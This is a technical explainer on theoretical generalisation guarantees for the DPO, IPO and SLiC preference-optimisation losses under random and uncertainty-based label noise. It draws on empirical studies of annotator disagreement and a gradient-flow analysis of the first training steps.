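# Generalisation of preference optimisation under noisy human feedback: what theory guarantees for DPO, IPO and SLiC after a finite number of training steps

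## Preference pairs, three training losses and what generalisation means

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a training algorithm then makes that response more probable relative to the other. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards responses with a high reward. In 2023 several groups proposed losses that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. These include DPO (direct preference optimisation), IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration).

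Some preference labels are wrong, and developers usually stop training early, so it is not obvious how often the trained model will rank a new pair of responses correctly. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) proved guarantees for this situation by treating the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses as cases of one formula.

### How a preference pair comes about

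Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*: a model writes two responses to each prompt, and human labellers state which one they prefer. Each judgement yields a preference pair, made up of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (for "win" and "lose"). Labellers compare responses because people do this more reliably than they score single responses, as Zhao, Joshi and colleagues noted in *SLiC-HF* (2023). Their data held 64,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, which came from models other than the one they trained. Such reuse is common because new labels cost money.

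For example, Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that covers many personas, with 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that do not. Every prompt is the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" followed by one statement. For the persona "risk-averse", one statement begins "I prefer to play it safe rather than taking bigger risks", so the preferred response is Yes and the rejected response is No. For a statement that does not fit, such as "I enjoy taking large risks with investments or decisions", No is preferred and Yes is rejected. The same formulas apply to most preference data, where a response runs to a paragraph or more and its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces that a model predicts one by one).

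Most work on preference data assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the true reward r*, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When the gap is 0, labellers are equally likely to choose either response. They choose the better response 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that circular preferences violate the assumption. Preferences with a consistent order can violate it too, because for any three responses, the gap between the first and third must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. This problem cannot arise when the only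 two responses are Yes and No.

### The reference model, β and the reward margin

RLHF seeks a model π with a high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

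π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, and as β grows without limit, the best policy becomes the reference model (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024, *Provably Robust DPO*).

Nobody can compute Z(x) cheaply, because it is a sum over every possible response. The step that made DPO possible was to solve the equation for the reward instead, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z terms cancel. What remains, for the model π_θ in training, is the reward margin:

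z = β [log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

The margin z is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It starts at zero for every pair because the trained model starts out identical to the reference model. Im and Li set β to 0.1 in their language-model runs. With that β, a margin of 0.3 means that the log-ratio has grown by 3, so the odds of Yes against No have grown by a factor of e³, or about 20. If the reference model gave the two words equal probability, the trained model now gives Yes about 95%.

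### Three losses and one flipped label

Training needs a function that turns margins into a quantity to minimise. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed that the task is ordinary binary classification, in which the sign of the margin is the prediction and the labeller's mark is the label. Ideally one would minimise the number of wrong signs. That count is flat almost everywhere, however, so gradient descent gets no direction from it, and a convex function f has to stand in for it. The result is the family of generalised preference optimisation (GPO) losses, the average of f(z) over the training pairs. Im and Li write the three cases as follows:

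- DPO: f(z) = −log σ(z), the logistic loss
- IPO: f(z) = (z − 1/2)², the squared loss
- SLiC: f(z) = max(0, 1 − z), the hinge loss

Tang and colleagues require f to slope downwards at zero, so that the first training step moves the margin in the right direction. Other classification losses also meet this condition, including the exponential loss of the AdaBoost algorithm, and each gives another member of the family.

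Papers define IPO and SLiC differently. Tang and colleagues write IPO as (z − 1)², while the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses the version with 1/2. The difference is larger for SLiC. Zhao and colleagues apply the hinge to the raw log-probabilities, with no reference model, and add a term that rewards high probability for a chosen target response. Im and Li prove their SLiC results for the hinge applied to the reward margin, so those results do not automatically apply to the original algorithm.

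All three losses fall as the margin increases from zero, but they behave differently at larger margins. The logistic loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly. The hinge loss is flat beyond a margin of 1. The squared loss reaches its minimum at 1/2 and then rises, so training pushes larger margins back down. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1/2 means the odds have grown about 150-fold, and a margin of 1 means about 22,000-fold, so both limits still allow large changes in the odds.

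Suppose training has brought the margin of Yes over No in the running example to 0.3. With the correct label, the loss is f(0.3). If a labeller mistakenly marked No as the better answer, y_w and y_l are swapped and the loss is f(−0.3). The table gives both cases. Its slopes show how the loss changes as the margin of Yes over No increases, and gradient descent moves against the slope.

| Loss | Correct label: loss | Correct label: slope | Flipped label: loss | Flipped label: slope |
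|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.554 | −0.426 | 0.854 | +0.574 |
| IPO | 0.040 | −0.400 | 0.640 | +1.600 |
| SLiC | 0.700 | −1.000 | 1.300 | +1.000 |

For DPO, the size of the slope is the probability, according to the model's margin, that the label is wrong. A margin of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% chance that Yes is the preferred answer, so the correct label gets a weight of 0.43 and the flipped one 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues explain the DPO update through this weight, which concentrates training on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. When some labels are wrong, the same weighting makes a flipped label pull harder than a correct one, here by a factor of about 1.3. The factor is 4 under IPO, and under SLiC the two pull equally hard. These ratios are for a margin of 0.3. At a margin of zero, where training begins, a correct and a flipped label pull equally hard in opposite directions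 under all three losses.

### Population risk

Im and Li measure success by the population risk, the probability that the reward margin is zero or negative on a new, correctly labelled pair:

R = P(z ≤ 0).

In the running example, a new pair could be the same question followed by "I would like stable, secure investments with low risk", a statement outside the training set. The model counts as right only if training has made Yes more likely relative to No. Ties count as errors, so an untrained model has a population risk of 1, not 1/2. Wills and colleagues use nearly the same measure, which they call contextual preference accuracy, but they give half credit for ties.

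Population risk, unlike training loss, is measured on new pairs and depends only on the sign of the margin. A model whose loss has fallen further can therefore make more errors. For example, a model with a margin of 0.3 on every pair has a DPO loss of 0.554, not far below the starting value of log 2, or 0.693, but makes no errors. A second model, with a margin of 3 on nine pairs out of ten and −1 on the tenth, has a loss of only 0.175 but gets a tenth of the pairs wrong.

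Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, reported how often a ranking model preferred their system's summaries to summaries written by people. Win rate depends on what the model itself writes, whereas population risk concerns pairs of responses supplied to it. Even for a supplied pair, a positive margin means only that the preferred response is more probable relative to the other than it was under the reference model. If the reference model had given No forty times the probability of Yes, a margin of 0.3 would still leave No about twice as probable as Yes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates reward accuracy, which uses the sign of the margin, from ranking accuracy, which uses only the model's probabilities. Population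 risk is the error rate corresponding to reward accuracy, and a low value does not by itself show that the model writes better responses.

### Short training and the classical bounds

Preference tuning usually stops after one to three passes over the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a single pass over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, depending on the model. Performance rose up to a point that varied with the task, and further tuning then reduced it. The preference stage in *EngGPT2* (2026) and the main runs in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) also lasted one pass. Im and Li made two passes. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for five passes to observe the whole course of training, and the loss on held-out data began to rise before the end.

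A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the error on new data based on what we know about the training. Im and Li argue that two classical kinds of bound are poorly suited to preference tuning. One kind applies to very large networks whose training loss is close to the minimum, but developers deliberately stop preference tuning before that point. Im and Li instead study the period of training in which the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value.

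The loss alone can establish little about accuracy at that stage. Wills and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss), where the excess is the model's expected logistic loss minus the lowest achievable one. If the correct answer is always certain, the lowest achievable loss is zero, so the excess is the loss itself. Random guessing comes within 50 percentage points of perfect accuracy, so the inequality is informative only when the loss is below 0.125. For the model with a margin of 0.3 on every pair, it allows a shortfall of 105 percentage points, although the actual shortfall is zero.

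The other classical kind of bound does not account for the training process, including the number of gradient steps. It typically holds for every model in some class at once, or depends on how far the finished network can be compressed. A guarantee for a whole class is weaker because it has to cover the worst models in the class, including ones that training could never reach in a few steps from the reference model.

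Wills and colleagues designed their finite-sample theorem to separate the error due to a failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption from the error due to limited data, but it also gives an idea of how large the error bounds are. It applies to the model with the lowest training loss in a given class, however one finds it. If training stops short of that minimum, the theorem still applies, but the excess training loss enters the bound as an extra term. Suppose there is no excess, the scores lie between −1 and 1, and the guarantee is to hold with 95% probability. On the 1,000 statements of the running example, the term for sampling error alone permits an accuracy 60 percentage points below the best possible, which is no guarantee. On 150,000 pairs, the gap it permits is 17 points, before adding the term for the size of the model class. A sharper result has to use more information about the particular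 case. Im and Li use the arrangement of the prompts in the model's internal representation and the path of the margins from zero over a limited number of steps.

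## Two models of wrong labels: random flips and uncertain judgements

Im and Li prove their guarantees for two models of label noise. In one, every label is equally likely to be wrong. In the other, labels are wrong more often when the two responses are close in quality.

### Uniform flips and uncertain judgements

In an ε-mislabelled dataset, the responses y_w and y_l in each pair are swapped with probability ε, the flip rate, independently of other pairs. A persona in Im and Li's experiments has about 900 training statements, so at ε = 0.2 about 180 of them, give or take a dozen, have the wrong answer marked as better. An obvious statement is as likely to be mislabelled as a borderline one. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information. Rates above 0.5 need no separate treatment, because anyone who knew the rate was that high could reverse every label.

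This model fits slips, such as a misread prompt or a click on the wrong button. It fits less well a careful labeller who can hardly tell the responses apart. For that case Im and Li define ω-uncertain data, in which the label is correct with probability

σ(Δ/ω), where Δ = r*(x, y_w) − r*(x, y_l).

Δ is the true reward gap and ω is the uncertainty level. Setting ω = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. The chance of a wrong label approaches zero as ω approaches zero, and approaches one half as ω grows. The table gives this chance.

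| True reward gap | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | 12% | 27% | 38% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% | 27% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 2% | 12% |

Wrong labels are therefore more common among pairs with a small gap. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 2 and the other half a gap of 0.2. At ω = 1, 28% of all labels are wrong, and about four fifths of the wrong labels are on the pairs with the smaller gap. Uniform flips at the same overall rate would be split equally between the two halves.

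Only the ratio of Δ to ω matters, so a value of ω can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used the same model of uncertainty and took the true rewards from a large reward model. To get 20% wrong labels, they set ω to 0.9 for summaries of Reddit posts and to 0.53 for dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They also found that different types of noise do similar harm at equal overall rates, which is one reason to convert ω into a flip rate.

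### Converting ω into an equivalent flip rate

Im and Li base the conversion on the embedding of each prompt, the vector that the model computes just before it predicts the next token. They model embeddings as vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Embeddings cluster around a mean direction μ₊ for prompts whose correct answer is Yes and μ₋ for those whose correct answer is No, with an angle of 2φ between the two directions. Within the Yes group, the density at an embedding x is proportional to exp(κ μ₊·x). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions, and a larger κ means a tighter group. A given κ produces a looser group in higher dimensions, so Im and Li also use the scaled concentration γ = 2κ/d.

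If the groups are equally large, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x belongs to the Yes group as σ(κ(μ₊ − μ₋)·x). Im and Li take this as the true probability that Yes is the preferred answer, so the true reward gap is κ(μ₊ − μ₋)·x. It differs from prompt to prompt, and so does the chance of a flip. The conversion replaces all these chances with one number:

ε_ω = σ(−(κ/ω) · [t₀(1 − cos 2φ) − sin 2φ · √(1 − t₀²)]).

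- κ/ω turns a difference in direction into a reward gap, measured in units of the uncertainty level.
- t₀ is the most likely cosine between an embedding and the mean direction of its own group. It equals (√(ν² + κ²) − ν)/κ, with ν = (d − 3)/2. In high dimensions it is about 0.41 for γ = 1 and 0.62 for γ = 2.
- t₀(1 − cos 2φ) is how much closer an embedding lies to its own mean than to the other one, if it strays from its own mean in a direction that has nothing to do with the other group.
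- sin 2φ · √(1 − t₀²) is a deduction for the worst case, in which the embedding strays straight towards the other group.

The paper misprints the formula in two places. The main text divides by 2κ in t₀, where the derivation gives κ, and the appendix proof has a plus sign instead of the minus sign inside the brackets.

The conversion requires t₀ > cos φ. The expression in square brackets equals 2 sin φ · sin(φ − arccos t₀), where arccos t₀ is the typical angle between an embedding and its own mean. This angle must therefore be less than half the angle between the two means, so that a typical embedding stays on its own side of the midline even in the worst case. Otherwise, ε_ω is at least 1/2 for every ω and the conversion is of no use. For groups at right angles to each other, the condition requires γ to be above about 2.8.

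Real embeddings may not meet this condition. For Llama-3.1-8B on the persona data, Im and Li report an average cosine of 0.956 between an embedding and its group's mean, which corresponds to an angle of 17°. To meet the condition, the means would have to be more than 34° apart. Im and Li also report an average embedding length of about 140 and, for the better separated of two personas, a distance of about 18 between the means. If both figures use the same scale, the angle between the means is only about 8°.

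The formula is also approximate, because it evaluates the chance of a flip at the single value t₀ instead of averaging over the whole group. Im and Li show that this adds an error of order 1/d. In their guarantee for uncertain labels, the highest tolerable noise rate drops by C/d for some constant C. They consider this drop insignificant for Llama models, where d is 4,096, although they do not calculate C.

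Apart from that error, ε_ω is an upper bound on the expected share of wrong labels, but it can be far too high. In hundreds of dimensions, a random deviation from one direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any other given direction, so the worst case rarely occurs. For example, with d = 512, γ = 2, an angle of 120° between the means and ω = 100, the formula gives 22%, but the actual share of wrong labels is about 1%. A guarantee in terms of ε_ω still holds in such a case, but it assumes far more noise than the data contain. Im and Li can reuse their proof from the uniform-flip case because correctly labelled embeddings lie further from the midline, on average, when the errors come from uncertainty.

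To set ω for a target flip rate in the experiments with language models, Im and Li trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to stand in for the true reward, then adjusted ω until the average chance of a flip was within 0.001 of the target. A flip rate of 25% required ω = 4.8 for the persona "desire to remove safety precautions" and ω = 26 for "willingness to make acausal trades" (bargains between parties that cannot influence each other). The second persona has better separated embeddings and therefore larger gaps, so it takes more uncertainty to produce the same flip rate.

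### How often labels disagree

The flip rate of a real dataset is hard to measure because nobody has the correct labels. Researchers instead compare one set of labels with another, and the result depends on which sets they choose.

Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from earlier work and concluded that 20–40% of the labels in use are noisy. The rates were 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots, 15–41% for AI judges on five datasets, and 21–37% for reward models on four. They define a noisy label as one that differs from the ground truth, for example from an expert's choice. For AI judges and reward models, however, the reference is usually an ordinary human labeller's choice, so mistakes by either the human or the model raise the rate.

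How often two labellers disagree does not by itself determine the flip rate. If each errs independently on a share ε of pairs, they disagree on a share 2ε(1 − ε). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 72.6% agreement among labellers at OpenAI. This corresponds to a flip rate of 16% if all pairs are equally hard, but 27% if the labellers guess on some pairs and are always right on the rest. The paper also cites about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. The crowd workers were wrong on about 37% of pairs if the researchers were always right, but on only about 25% if both groups erred independently and equally often. Agreement rates do not measure biases that all labellers share.

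Im and Li put the noise in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, at 25–30%. Estimates of this size come from two quite different measurements. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, each time in a different random order. For each pair of responses, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels, and close to zero for others. In one pair with an average near zero, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. In one response, the assistant asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and in the other, it asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

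As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label held-out pairs. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average difference, 54% of those near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, but such a steep decline is hard to explain unless many of the labels in the lowest group are wrong.

The other measurement, from *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used people. Three members of the authors' laboratory relabelled 160 pairs from HH-RLHF and could also mark both responses as good or both as bad. The majority preferred the originally rejected response on 25% of the pairs, with a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. On another 25%, the majority found both responses bad. The original labellers had to choose one response even in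 those cases, so the share of labels that give no useful guidance could be well above 25%.

Newer studies measure other kinds of disagreement, including how often people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. The ω model predicts this difference, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

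Other evidence also suggests that errors are concentrated in close pairs. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a dataset with several annotators per pair, and found some evidence that strongly stated preferences predict agreement with a further annotator. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models the same comparisons repeatedly. The models changed their verdict about 14% of the time on average, but the rate was 4–6% for the median question and around 50% for the worst, a pattern that uniform flips would not produce.

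Two further results fit the ω model less well. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The majority labels of the two groups differed on about half the pairs, whether the models that wrote the responses were close in overall quality or far apart. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed with each other only 56% of the time, and no more often when the gap between the arguments was large. But neither study measured the true gap for each pair directly. Jha used the average quality of the two models, which is a poor guide to a single pair of responses, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* used scores from an AI judge.

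AI labels often match a human majority better than people match each other. On persuasiveness, the AI judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), AI labels agreed with the majority of three people on 81% of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues. But a majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so it is a steadier reference than one person's judgement. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used each participant's own clear preferences as the reference, an AI judge matched them only 60% of the time, and existing reward models 59%.

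### When a minority label is not a mistake

At ω = 1, the randomness of the labels conveys how strong each preference is, so not every departure from the reference label is an error. Suppose labellers choose one response over another 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this frequency corresponds to a reward gap of 2, which can be inferred only because 12% of the labels go the other way. If the better response always won, a gap of 0.2 and a gap of 4 would produce identical labels, and the DPO loss would keep falling as the margins grew without limit. Population risk, however, depends only on the sign of the margin, so by that measure the same 12% are errors.

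The share of such labels can be large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the label the true reward alone would have given. In Gao and colleagues' data, ω = 1 corresponds to roughly 21% wrong labels for the Reddit summaries and 29% for the dialogues. An error rate of 25% in a real dataset could therefore come entirely from labellers who behave as the Bradley-Terry model describes, without any random flips.

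The same response should win under both standards. Whenever the gap is positive, more than half the labels favour the better response, so a model that fits the label frequencies correctly also gets the signs right. The standards differ in how they treat the minority labels. Reversing them all would make ranking easier to learn but erase the information about how strong each preference is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting that information separately, by asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger.

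People with different tastes or values can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. They examined samples by hand and concluded that factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. In one example, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either the 356-word response or the 53-word one. Yeh and colleagues found much the same in HH-RLHF. When their annotators disagreed, it was usually because the question was subjective, or because they applied different criteria or different thresholds for the same criterion.

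*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides a true label, and treats disagreement rooted in people's beliefs and experience as signal. Im and Li's definitions don't cover such disagreement, because they assume one true reward r* for everybody. When readers want different things, a pair's flip rate is undefined until someone decides whose preference counts.

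The two kinds of wrong label are hard to tell apart from the labels alone. On MultiPref pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, Jha found that the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This could reflect a systematic difference between the groups, but random slips could also explain it. If each of the four annotators independently mislabelled 18% of pairs, and we ignore ties, the groups would contradict each other about 9% of the time even if they had the same values. Better evidence for a real difference is that three AI judges all agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

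Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on such labels can be reasonable. But they point out that the same inconsistency can come from someone who has no view, or whose choice depends on the wording of the question or the order of the responses. In 18.6% of cases in their data, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, classify labels as clean or flipped and add a third category, ties, for pairs with no clear preference. Neither label is correct for a tie, so neither can be called flipped.

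The persona data avoid most of these difficulties, so Im and Li chose them over HH-RLHF. This choice let them start from nearly clean labels and add a known amount of noise.

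## How the first gradient steps turn noisy labels into a decision boundary

The persona data also simplify the theory because every response is a single token, Yes or No. If training changes only the model's last layer, Im and Li can write down exactly how each training pair changes the reward margin of every other pair. At the first step, the boundary between Yes and No depends only on the embeddings and their labels for all three losses.

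### From weights to margins

The last layer of a language model is a matrix W with one row per token. The model's score for a token is the dot product of that token's row with the prompt's embedding g(x), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The log-probability of Yes minus that of No is simply the difference between their scores, because the normalising constant cancels. Let y_w and y_l stand for vectors with a 1 at the position of the preferred or rejected token and 0 elsewhere, and let W₀ be the last layer of the reference model. The reward margin of pair i is then

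z_i = β (y_w,i − y_l,i)ᵀ (W − W₀) g(x_i).

Training lowers the average of f(z_i) over N pairs. Im and Li replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for very small steps:

τ dW/dt = −(β/N) Σ_i f′(z_i) (y_w,i − y_l,i) g(x_i)ᵀ.

Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, k steps at learning rate η correspond to time t = kητ. Since f′ is negative at the start, each pair adds a multiple of its embedding to the row of its preferred token and subtracts the same amount from the row of its rejected token.

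Multiplying this equation by β(y_w,j − y_l,j)ᵀ on the left and by g(x_j) on the right gives the speed at which the margin of pair j changes:

τ dz_j/dt = (β²/N) Σ_i [−f′(z_i)] · R_ij · S_ij.

The term for pair i contains its current slope and two factors that do not change during training:

- R_ij = (y_w,j − y_l,j)·(y_w,i − y_l,i) compares the responses. It is 2 if both pairs prefer Yes to No, and −2 if one prefers Yes and the other No. Pairs with no token in common have R_ij = 0 and do not affect each other.
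- S_ij = g(x_j)·g(x_i) measures how similar the two embeddings are.

The margin of a new pair follows the same equation, with the new pair's embedding and responses in place of those of pair j. Training changes this margin without using the new pair, and this is how the model generalises.

Suppose the embedding of the new statement about stable, low-risk investments, for which Yes is right, has a similarity of 0.8 with the training statement about playing it safe and 0.6 with the one about enjoying large risks. The first training statement contributes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the second −2 × 0.6 = −1.2, so the new statement's margin rises in proportion to 0.4. If a labeller marks the first training statement wrongly, its contribution becomes −1.6, the total becomes −2.8, and the margin falls. When all the embeddings are similar, the contributions of correct labels from the two groups largely cancel,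 so only the small difference in similarity is useful, and a wrong label can outweigh it.

This derivation holds the embeddings fixed, but full fine-tuning changes them too. For responses of several tokens, the equation has more terms, and Im and Li do not prove a guarantee for this case.

### The first direction

Every margin is zero when training begins, so every pair has the same slope, f′(0). For Yes/No data, let u be the change in the Yes row of W minus the change in the No row. The margin of Yes over No for any prompt is then βu·g(x), and the boundary consists of the embeddings at right angles to u. Let ℓ_i be +1 if the label of pair i favours Yes and −1 if it favours No. The initial movement of u is

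τ du/dt = −f′(0) · (2β/N) Σ_i ℓ_i g(x_i).

If equally many labels favour Yes and No, the right-hand side equals −f′(0) · β · (μ_Yes − μ_No), where μ_Yes and μ_No are the mean embeddings of the prompts labelled Yes and No. Both means include the mislabelled prompts. After one step, the model favours Yes for a new prompt if the prompt's embedding has a larger dot product with μ_Yes than with μ_No.

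The loss function affects the first step only through f′(0), which is −1/2 for DPO and −1 for IPO and SLiC, so DPO starts in the same direction as the other two but at half the speed. Every loss in the GPO family shares this initial direction on a given set of labels, so no choice within the family makes the ranking more robust to noise at the first step.

A random flip reverses the sign of ℓ_i, so a pair contributes, on average, (1 − ε) times its correct value plus ε times the opposite, which is 1 − 2ε times the correct value. Because this factor is the same for every pair, the whole sum is, on average, multiplied by 1 − 2ε and keeps its direction. A flip rate of 20% leaves 60% of the signal, and a rate of 40% leaves only 20%.

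Uncertain judgements shrink some examples' contributions to the first steps more than others', because labels near the midline between the two groups are close to random. In Im and Li's model of the embeddings, the two groups are mirror images, and so are their chances of error, so the average contribution still points in the direction of μ₊ − μ₋. Errors that favour one side break this symmetry and can change the direction.

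### What the shrinkage does to accuracy

Label flips raise population risk because they shrink the signal without shrinking the random scatter of the embeddings. Shrinking the signal alone would leave the sign of every margin, and therefore the risk, unchanged. We can calculate the increase in risk in a simplified example that replaces Im and Li's distribution with a Gaussian.

Suppose the two groups have means at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin, and embeddings scatter around their group's mean with standard deviation 1 in each of d dimensions. Let s be the distance from the origin to either mean, which serves as a signal-to-noise ratio. The average of ℓ_i g(x_i) over N pairs has a component of about (1 − 2ε)s in the true direction. The scatter adds a random component of length about √(d/N), nearly all of it at right angles to the true direction. The accuracy on new prompts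 depends on the angle between the learned direction and the true one:

accuracy ≈ Φ( s / √(1 + d / (N s² (1 − 2ε)²)) ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The table uses s = 2 and d = 512. Even a perfect direction would reach only 97.7%, because the groups overlap.

| Flip rate | Accuracy with 1,000 pairs | Accuracy with 10,000 pairs | Clean pairs equivalent to 1,000 noisy ones |
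|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 98% | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 98% | 360 |
| 0.3 | 93% | 97% | 160 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 96% | 40 |
| 0.45 | 70% | 91% | 10 |

At a flip rate of 0.2, the loss of accuracy is hardly noticeable, although the noise reduces the effective data by nearly two thirds. With 1,000 pairs, the learned direction is about 20° away from the true one if the labels are clean, and about 61° away at a flip rate of 0.4. The number of pairs N and the flip rate ε appear in the formula only through N(1 − 2ε)², so more data can make up for any flip rate below one half. The number of pairs needed to match clean labels rises steeply near one half, to 25 times as many at 0.4 and 100 times as many at 0.45.

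The example is favourable in one respect, because its two means point in opposite directions, whereas real embeddings share a large component. That shared component matters because the boundary has to pass through the origin. If more labels happen to favour Yes than No, the first step adds some of the shared component to u, which raises the margin of Yes for every prompt, whichever answer is right.

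Im and Li's measurements for Llama-3.1-8B indicate the size of this effect, if their figures for length and separation use the same scale. For the better separated persona, the common part of the embeddings has a length of about 130, while each group's mean lies only about 9 to either side of it. With 900 clean labels, an excess of five Yes labels would be enough for the common part to outweigh the difference between the groups. Most prompts would then get a margin of the same sign, which would be wrong for about half of them. Random flips at a 20% rate typically create an excess of about 24 labels in either direction.

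This calculation applies to one step of plain gradient descent on the last layer. It explains why a guarantee based on the direction of the first step needs groups whose means point in very different directions. It does not predict the results of Im and Li's language-model runs, because those runs trained all the parameters with the optimiser AdamW.

### How long the first direction lasts

As the margins grow, the slopes f′(z_i) stop being equal and the boundary starts to turn. Im and Li's boundary-shift lemma limits how fast this can happen. It assumes embeddings of length 1 and a loss whose second derivative is at most D in absolute value. Up to the time

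t = sin(δ) τ / (4β²D),

the boundary stays within an angle δ of its initial position. The proof follows the margin of Yes over No for an arbitrary prompt whose embedding lies at an angle of more than δ from the initial boundary:

1. Let b be the initial value of τ du/dt and |b| its length. The margin starts to move at a speed of at least β|b| sin(δ)/τ, upwards on one side of the boundary and downwards on the other.
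2. The speed can change only because the slopes f′(z_i) change, and each slope changes at a rate of at most D times the speed of its own margin. Since the response factor is at most 2 and the similarity at most 1 in absolute value, the speed of the new margin changes at a rate of at most 2β²D/τ times the highest speed of any training margin.
3. No margin starts faster than β|b|/τ. As long as no speed has changed by more than this amount, none exceeds 2β|b|/τ, so speeds change at a rate of at most 4β³D|b|/τ².
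4. By time t, the speed of the new margin has therefore changed by at most 4β³D|b|t/τ². This remains below the initial speed in step 1 until the time limit. Until then, the margin keeps moving the way it started and keeps its sign, so the boundary cannot have reached the prompt.

Step 2 of the published proof mistakenly uses the speed of the new margin instead of the speeds of the training margins. The result still holds, because the bound in step 3 applies to both. Im and Li also define D as the largest second derivative of the loss over margins of zero or more. Mislabelled training pairs usually acquire negative margins, so the proof needs D to cover those too. This doesn't change D for DPO or IPO, but the exponential loss then has no finite D, because its second derivative grows without bound as the margin becomes more negative.

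The table gives the time limits for β = 0.1, along with the largest margin that any pair could have reached by then.

| Loss | D | Time limit | Largest possible margin by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1/4 | 100 τ sin δ | about sin δ |
| IPO | 2 | 12.5 τ sin δ | about 0.25 sin δ |
| SLiC | 1/(2β) = 5 | 5 τ sin δ | about 0.1 sin δ |

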